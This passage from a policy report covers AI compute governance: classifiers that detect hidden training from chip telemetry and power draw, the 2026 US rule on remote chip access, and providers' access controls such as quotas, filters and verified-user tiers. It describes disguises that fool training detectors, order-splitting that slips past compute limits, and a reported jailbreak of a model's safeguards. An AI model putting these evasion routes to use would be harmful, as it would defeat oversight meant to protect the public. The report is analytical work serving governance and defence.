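| Traffic to the internet | Training needs little, while a chatbot constantly exchanges messages with users | Yes, by adding traffic |
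| Power draw and chip activity | Training is steady and rhythmic, while inference follows demand | Yes, often at a large cost in speed |

The rhythm comes from how large models are trained. Each chip works on its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results, adjust the model and start again. A cycle takes about a second, and power drops by around 30% during the exchange. Because so many chips do this together, the rhythm is visible in a whole building's power draw. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes larger swings, in which a facility's power falls from near its maximum toward 20–25% within seconds and then recovers.

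Inference uses power more irregularly than training because users send their questions at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which the simultaneous peaks of training left about 3% of the power capacity free for additional servers, compared with about 21% for inference.

Early tests of automatic classification looked promising. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs with ten different model designs. But they note that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

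Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a larger test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they read nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including those for power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at recognizing training, catching 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other jobs.

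Even this error rate produces many false alarms when hidden training is rare. Suppose a provider's customers declare that 1,000 large jobs are not training, and ten of those declarations are false. The classifier would flag all ten and about 30 honest jobs, so three out of four alarms would be wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest using a classifier to check what customers declare and investigating further when the result is uncertain, so that a false alarm leads to a phone call rather than a report to the government.

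Customers who want to hide what they are running will try to fool the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Each time, they used a classifier that had not been trained on that disguise. Accuracy averaged 92%, but it fell below 90% for five families and ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases.

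These results depend on accurate counter readings. A cloud customer normally can't tamper with the readings because the provider controls the underlying system. But some customers rent "bare metal" machines and run all the software themselves, so the readings may pass through software they control. Even then, the provider controls the network and can put its own sensor on the power supply.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a sensor on the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Training stood out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power as it updates the model.

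They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The same penalties would raise the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s from $140 million to between $195 million and $456 million. The hardest disguise to detect mixed decoy inference with a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power. This form of fine-tuning is better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a new one.

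One power meter for a whole data center would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which such a meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method caught 87% of the disguised runs. Nearly all the rest would have escaped detection however long the monitoring continued, but in a small experiment this disguise required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

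No one has yet tested the method on a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues also note that legitimate jobs can have the same rhythm, for instance when a company runs a model through a large batch of test questions. An operator could hide the rhythm with batteries that charge and discharge in every cycle, unless the inspector put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

Training is also harder to identify because it increasingly includes inference. Chips that only generate answers for reinforcement learning may look to a provider as if they were serving customers. None of these signals can show where the training data came from, so a company distilling a rival's model looks much like any other company training a model.

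### Privacy, trade secrets and attestation

Cloud customers pay partly for confidentiality. A frontier developer's weights and training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft build AI models that compete with those of their cloud customers. Heim and colleagues say that giving providers direct access to customers' code and data would be unacceptable, but they think the information providers already collect is enough to recognize large training runs.

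Chip-hours and total power use reveal little about a model, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used detailed measurements of physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. A provider that installed fast power sensors to catch hidden training would therefore have to protect the recordings as carefully as the customer's own files.

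Identity checks raise other privacy problems. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and a foreign company may not want an American provider to report on it to the American government. If the rules were too intrusive, customers could move to providers elsewhere. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the customer's own government instead.

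Cloud companies might also need to compare customer lists to find customers who use several providers, but comparing them could violate antitrust law. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. It wouldn't help if a customer used a different shell company with each provider.

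The most ambitious answer to the privacy objections is attestation, in which secure hardware proves a fact about a job without exposing the rest. Nvidia's H100 and many modern processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In a typical design, attestation works as follows:

1. The customer loads its program and data into the protected area.
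2. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the hash and the agreed result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The provider or regulator checks the signature and confirms that the hash belongs to an approved program.

The result could be a safety test score or the number of operations in a training run. A developer could then prove that its run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without revealing how it trained the model.

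Counting operations across thousands of chips is more complicated. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An inspector could trace the receipts back from the finished weights to the random numbers that training started with, and add up the computation. The receipts could also contain hashes of the training data, so the developer could later prove to an auditor which data it used.

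Cloud companies already sell confidential computing based on trusted execution environments, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these uses in production. Chips also have counters for their operations, but manufacturers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If they started now, it would be widespread by 2032 at the earliest.

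Attestation also can't rule out that the customer had other chips elsewhere, because it shows only what a particular set of chips did. And if customers can use the protected area without attesting to anything, the provider learns less, because the protected area hides the program and data that an investigator might otherwise have obtained with a warrant.

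## What does the 2026 US rule on remote access to chips require?

Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a license before advanced chips can go to a foreign data center that supplies Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power. Before then, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have identified some of these customers to the US government but would not have stopped them from renting.

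### Why renting was legal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened its export controls on advanced chips since October 2022. A seller already needed a license to send such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to Malaysia. But a company that rents chips never receives them. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

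Chinese AI companies made good use of this. Parekh cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading developers. He adds that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

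For certain transactions, the Diffusion Rule required a buyer in one of 18 favored places, such as Japan or the United Kingdom, to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside that group, including by renting out access to them. According to a summary on JD Supra, BIS had to receive the certificate before the export if the shipment exceeded 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP, the export-control measure of chip speed), equal to about 16,000 H100s.

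The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the government had written the old rule without formally consulting the industry, and called it "poorly calibrated". In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. The 2026 rule formally removes most of the old one, including the control on model weights.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses to ship certain chips to China with case-by-case review. By August, however, officials were drafting limits on renting chips, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

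A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would write control over remote access into export law. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending legislation on December 4. A statute would be harder to undo than a BIS rule, as the fate of the Diffusion Rule suggests, and it would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling a service it had long treated as outside its rules.

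### Who needs a license?

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the new rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. The legal mechanism is less direct, because the rule controls the movement and use of the chips rather than the rental itself. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them between foreign countries, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. This requirement covers data centers anywhere outside the United States.

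Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a firm in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The rule considers where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered as well as where the customer is, so the Singaporean firm counts as Chinese. The restricted places are Macau and the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. At about 15,800 TPP each, the 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so the order needs a license.

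If the cloud company buys the chips for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to the Singaporean firm, the change of use itself requires a license. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this holds even for an owner that had no part in the original export. Building the American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement either. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply here.

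The rule depends heavily on what counts as "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. But a seller that investigates properly and is still deceived by a front company may not have knowledge in the legal sense, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of identity checks.

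Rentals that need a license can still go ahead if BIS approves them. BIS will decide applications case by case, and outsiders can't yet tell how many it will approve. The rule as written would let BIS allow most existing rentals to continue or refuse nearly all of them.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media company shows next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This is reasonable in principle, but the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, do both. To rely on the exemption, a data center needs to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. Most research on recognizing workloads has focused on separating training from inference, which does not distinguish training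 a recommender system from training a language model.

Data centers already supplying such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which is a clearer threat to future chip shipments than to the chips they already have. The rule also makes claims about the legal status of earlier Chinese rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, which matters to operators that had relied on the 2009 opinion.

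The controls apply to chips sent or used abroad, so they seem not to cover an American data center that bought its chips in the US. A Chinese company might still be able to rent chips in Virginia that it can no longer rent in Malaysia. The American provider would know about the rental, but the identity checks proposed in 2024 are still not in force.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

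TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 2,400 of the older A100s. Newer, faster chips use up the allowance in smaller numbers, so BIS doesn't have to rewrite the rule for each generation.

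At 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform:

760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP per day

At that rate, a customer just under the limit would need a little over a year to reach the EU's training-compute threshold and ten and a half years to reach the American states' threshold.

| Training run | Compute | Time needed on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, pre-training only | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | About 3 months |
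| EU threshold | 10^25 FLOP | About 13 months |
| Threshold in California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | About 10.5 years |
| GPT-6 Astra, by the *New York Times* estimate | Nearly 10^27 FLOP | About 100 years |

TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, and FLOP measure how much it has computed. A limit on capacity is easier to apply, because the number of chips is in the contract before the customer runs anything, and nobody has to keep a running total. But it doesn't limit how much a customer computes over time. A customer who rents 700 H100s for three years can do more computing than one who rents 1,000 for two years, yet only the one renting 1,000 needs a license.

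Training for longer on fewer chips is little help at the frontier, because a model that took ten years to train would be obsolete by the time it was finished. A developer that wants to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 33,000 H100s, more than 40 times the limit. The rule therefore restricts the largest training runs much more than efficient small models. A company could pre-train a model like V4-Flash in a few months without a license, though it would have to rent more chips or wait longer for the experiments and later training it also needs.

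The two measures also treat number formats differently. An H100 can handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because each number has half as many bits. The compute thresholds count only operations. If a developer could do all its training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, 760 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over six months.

### Can a customer split its order?

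The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", so customers can't get around the limit of 760 chips by renting 700 at each of several linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool their machines, share out the work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. The connection can be purely digital, so two linked sites in different countries count as one site with 800 H100s if each has 400.

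Sites without such links count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, or 7,000 in all, without any site exceeding the limit. If the chips worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks and 10^26 in about 14 months. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might add them together, and whether to separate the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. This is legitimate compliance advice, but it also shows where the rule gives companies a reason to split up computing to stay under the limit, as people split bank transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit.

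Training one model across all ten sites would be slower than in a single cluster, because the chips have to exchange results over longer distances. It might also make the sites count as linked. The definition describes how the facilities are networked, so it is less clear whether it covers unrelated data centers that the customer connects with its own software.

A developer can also make good use of separate sites without connecting them. It can run different experiments at each, generate answers for reinforcement learning, or train specialist models separately and distill them into one, as DeepSeek did for V4. If the sites belong to different operators, each knows only about its own 700 chips, and perhaps only the customer knows the total. A rule that depends on the seller's knowledge is weak against this kind of splitting. BIS could add up all the capacity that one company and its affiliates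 rent, but it would need reports from operators around the world.

### The five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which someone there passes the chips on to a forbidden buyer. The 12 million TPP allowance does not apply to this license requirement.

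Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, don't need this license. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that monthly reports are a condition of the exemption. The American company still needs a license if it will supply Chinese customers above the limit.

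These licenses could partly make up for the weakness against split orders. Before chips reach non-American companies in the five countries, BIS can ask who will use them, even if no single site will hit the limit. A customer can avoid that check by renting in a country that isn't on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls on chips under the rule.

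Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the government has not published its evidence against each country or shown how much diversion the new licenses would prevent beyond what better enforcement of the existing controls would. The criticism is fair, although some of the evidence may come from investigations still under way, including one into the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

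### How people have reacted

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he or she had never seen such a thing. BIS also skipped the normal comment period before a rule takes effect by issuing an "interim final rule", a form that agencies often reserve for emergencies, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes.

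Some companies have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply smaller specialist cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms. A seller can check compliance with a total ban more easily than whether ten rentals add up to 12 million TPP. While it lasts, the refusal closes part of the gap that the rule leaves for small and unlinked sites, but it also cuts off customers who are allowed to rent.

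The commercial effects seem large. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule appeared. But not all of the recent caution comes from the rule. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers had stopped work on about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia by November 13. BIS had not yet issued the rule, but investors were worried about the smuggling investigations and the prospect of new controls.

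SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run their finished models abroad. The rule would be weak against this approach because a company can spread inference over many unlinked data centers, each of which can process a user's question on its own. The rule's effect on training depends on how many good chips the companies can get in China.

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), the country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first told operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once they were clear. He also wanted the US government to explain how the licenses would work and how the rule would affect operators that serve third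 parties.

But two weeks later he told parliament that Malaysia could not be expected to enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and asked the US government for a list of the importers. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim refused to accept any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips in Malaysia.

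Johari's complaint raises perhaps the most serious doubt about enforcement. BIS officials in Washington can refuse a license, but checking who is using the chips in Johor is much easier with help from the local authorities, who lack basic records. License applications and American companies' monthly reports could help fill that gap if BIS shares what it learns, but they won't cover chips that were smuggled in or arrived before the rule.

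BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP limit and the method of adding sites together to be among the main subjects. Any changes may come too late for existing services, which need licenses 29 days after comments close.

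## How is access to a finished model limited?

A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia may still be able to open an account with an American AI company and query a model that took far more chips to train. Whether it succeeds depends on the American company's access controls, which work only while that company keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud partner's.

### Between the user and the model

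Providers use at least eight kinds of control, each aimed at a somewhat different harm.

| Control | Harm it mainly addresses | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Misuse by people who would avoid giving their names, or whom the provider has already banned | A false or borrowed identity |
| Country check | Use by rival states and their companies | A foreign subsidiary, or software that hides the user's location |
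| Quota on queries | Mass copying of answers, and repeated tries at a forbidden task | More accounts |
| Limit on computation per task | Hard tasks that need long reasoning or many tries | Dividing the task into parts |
| Filters on requests and answers | Help with weapons or hacking | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards |
| Pattern detection across accounts | Attacks spread over many requests or users | Accounts that seem unrelated |
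| Retained logs | New kinds of attack that the filters missed | An exemption from data retention |
| Staged release | Attacks that come before defenders are ready | Theft, or a careless early partner |

Identity checks vary widely. OpenAI raises the limits on a business account as the customer spends more, and Ansari gives the qualifying totals as $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Payment records don't show what customers intend to use the model for.

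Checks on a user's country are easy to confuse with controls over where data is processed. OpenAI keeps a list of supported countries, which limits who can use its models. Several providers also let customers choose which region's data centers process their requests. This choice helps a European bank keep its data in Europe, but it doesn't keep out a user in a restricted country who appears to be somewhere else.

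Most filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for forbidden subjects in requests or answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A flagged request went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice of the switch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Testers in a bug bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks nobody can completely rule out universal jailbreaks, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch an attacker in time.

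Other providers leave some of the filtering to the businesses that build on their models. OpenAI offers a free classifier that a business can run before or after each request, and Google lets customers set how strictly it blocks four kinds of harmful content. If a regulator required only "output filtering", the protection would therefore differ considerably between companies.

A filter that reads one request at a time can miss an attack split across hundreds of requests. A provider needs records to find such attacks. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, the tier above Opus. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days under its standard terms.

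Many businesses don't want an AI company to hold their data for even 30 days. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system in which business customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. The system protects an honest company's secrets and could help it catch a rogue employee. It is a weaker check on a company that is itself the attacker, because Anthropic's automated detection is then the only safeguard.

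Staged release gives defenders time to fix software vulnerabilities before attackers get a similar model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to about 50 partners under a program called Project Glasswing. CyberScoop reports that the model had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities by June, when Anthropic added about 150 organizations in 15 countries.

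### When does a quota help?

Suppose that a model produces a working attack program once in 1,000 tries, and that each query is an independent try. The chance of at least one success in n queries is 1 − 0.999^n:

| Queries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Someone with 20 accounts can make 1,000 queries under a limit of 50 per account. If accounts cost $10 each (an invented price), the 19 extra accounts cost $190 and raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 63%. If the quota renews every day, an attacker with one account can reach the same chance in 20 days. A quota therefore restricts attackers only if accounts are scarce and the limit covers a long period.

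Companies' published limits are much looser than this. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute, so one account could send 1,000 short requests in 20 minutes. The highest standard tier allows 4,000 a minute. Providers use such limits both to share out their computing capacity and to prevent abuse. Limits generous enough for a busy software company won't stop someone who needs only 1,000 tries.

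Counting queries also misses the work done within each query. An AI agent can write a program, test it, and try again many times before it replies. If it makes 20 attempts per query, 50 queries allow 1,000 attempts. The provider would also have to limit the computation per task. This is technically easy because the major providers already count the tokens a model uses in reasoning, but the customers who pay most for a frontier model often want these long tasks.

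Quotas work better against copying. At a limit of 50 queries a day per account, a company that wants a million answers to train its own model could use 1,000 accounts for 20 days. Managing 1,000 accounts without leaving a detectable pattern is harder than managing 20.

Detection can be about as effective as a quota. If each failed query carried a 1% chance that the provider would notice the attacker and ban them permanently, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding would be about 9%, however many queries the account allowed. That is almost as good as a 50-query limit that nobody could evade, and honest customers could use the model as much as they liked. Like a quota, detection depends on a good identity check.

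### Fewer restrictions for verified users

Anthropic offers essentially the same model under two names. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for security professionals. These tiers replaced a single level in October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
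|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Also a single company login and malware protection on managed devices |
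| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs a recognized accreditation or a similar public credential. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted sample of recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for Specialized Access.

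Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Members can use the program only for their own organization's security unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. Most members must accept data retention. If an organization exceeds its user limit in Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose the program's benefits until it is back within the limit.

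The security conditions guard against a criminal stealing a genuine security firm's login, which identity checks don't address. Replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen key is useful. But Anthropic asks organizations to attest that they meet these conditions, so it partly relies on their word. A front company could also meet the registration requirement by waiting a year, though two certified testers and a convincing work sample would be harder to fake.

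Honest applicants can still be refused access. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting applicants, including the risk that a government could compel them to share access. A competent security firm may therefore have no way to qualify if it is based in a country where this risk is high. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

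The Life Sciences Verification Program similarly loosens the biology safeguards for biologists doing professional research and development. It keeps the other safeguards, so a vaccine researcher doesn't also get help writing exploits. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1, which was initially available only to a set of American organizations.

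In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider release. Its ordinary spending tiers let customers use a model more but do not loosen its safeguards.

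### The June 2026 order

OpenAI's delay came two weeks after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models altogether. On June 12, soon after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

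Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Even a list of its customers' nationalities might not have been enough, because a provider can know who its customer is without knowing who is using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a business may build a model into software that its foreign staff use without logging in to Anthropic.

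The dispute began with a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the government's account from David Sacks, who said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past the model's safeguards. Sacks described the result as making a cyber weapon operable, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Heim and colleagues had feared that such suppliers might collude with developers, but in this case one apparently reported a developer to the government.

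Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account, describing the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

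The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to require one company to obtain a license, effective immediately, without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that Lutnick's letter cited this risk.

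Lawyers doubted whether these powers covered access to a model. Export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any such item. It also treated remote access as an export, which contradicted BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing. The regulation on military intelligence covers particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

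Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible. The weights fit the definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when someone sends a query. The government could instead argue that dangerous answers are controlled information. Whether that would justify blocking all foreign access depends on how well the filters work, which was in dispute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and that BIS has said potential access to information isn't a release of it.

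Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to deal with a jailbreak. If the technique really produced cyber weapons, American criminals could have used it too. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, it could have complied with the order while leaving the jailbreak available to Americans. The order makes more sense as an attempt to keep the models from rival governments, whose agents would presumably try to pass as Americans.

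On June 26, Lutnick partly reversed the order. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, and DW noted that the administration had not said how it would vet organizations. The government later lifted the controls, and by August the public was using Fable 5 again.

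Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. The June order had no published criteria for blocking a model or restoring access to it, so other developers couldn't tell from it how safe a model had to be. BIS's November rule on chips avoided the weakest part of the argument behind the June order because it doesn't regulate remote access directly.

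### Which controls hold up against whom?

Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms: six that monitor inference, seven that verify what happened and seven that restrict inference. It bases the ratings on documentation published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026, though it surveys Amazon's in less detail.

Each mechanism gets one of four readiness ratings. Fifteen are already in commercial use, including account checks, token counts, rate limits and output filters. Two could be ready in two to three years, including attestation that a particular model ran in protected hardware. Two more, including mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer, need perhaps five to ten years of research. The last, monitoring the energy used by each request, is speculative.

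Ansari then rates every mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, formed from three levels of capability and four roles. The roles are the developer, the operator that runs the model, the user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it. The results for users and operators show how quickly protection falls away:

| Adversary's capability | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against the operator |
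|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A state that runs its own copy of the model controls the logs, filters and quotas, and can switch them off. Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against such a state and three partly effective: protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on a model's actions, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits is hard to accept. Ansari argues that even a state would have to use a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, but a state with its own data centers and a copy of the weights doesn't need one.

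Retraining a model can remove its tendency to refuse requests, but it does not disable account limits or a separate classifier on the provider's servers. Providers therefore have good reason to keep some safeguards outside the model, particularly if they let customers fine-tune it.

A "currently deployable" rating means that some company sells a product that a regulator could build on, whether or not it is good enough for the purpose. Reports of safety tests get this rating, for example, although the developer can choose which results to disclose. Ansari also rates these reports adequate against a state that retrains a model, but acknowledges that this rating reflects the best case and needs to be re-examined.

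The ratings are also judgments, not experimental results. A second person rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms, giving the same rating on five and differing by one point on the other two. Agreement was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it, on a standard scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Seven mechanisms are too few to establish much about the ratings' reliability, and this check didn't cover the 240 ratings against adversaries. The broad pattern is still convincing because it follows from who controls the machines, but another rater could easily produce different counts in the table.

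### What do the restrictions cost?

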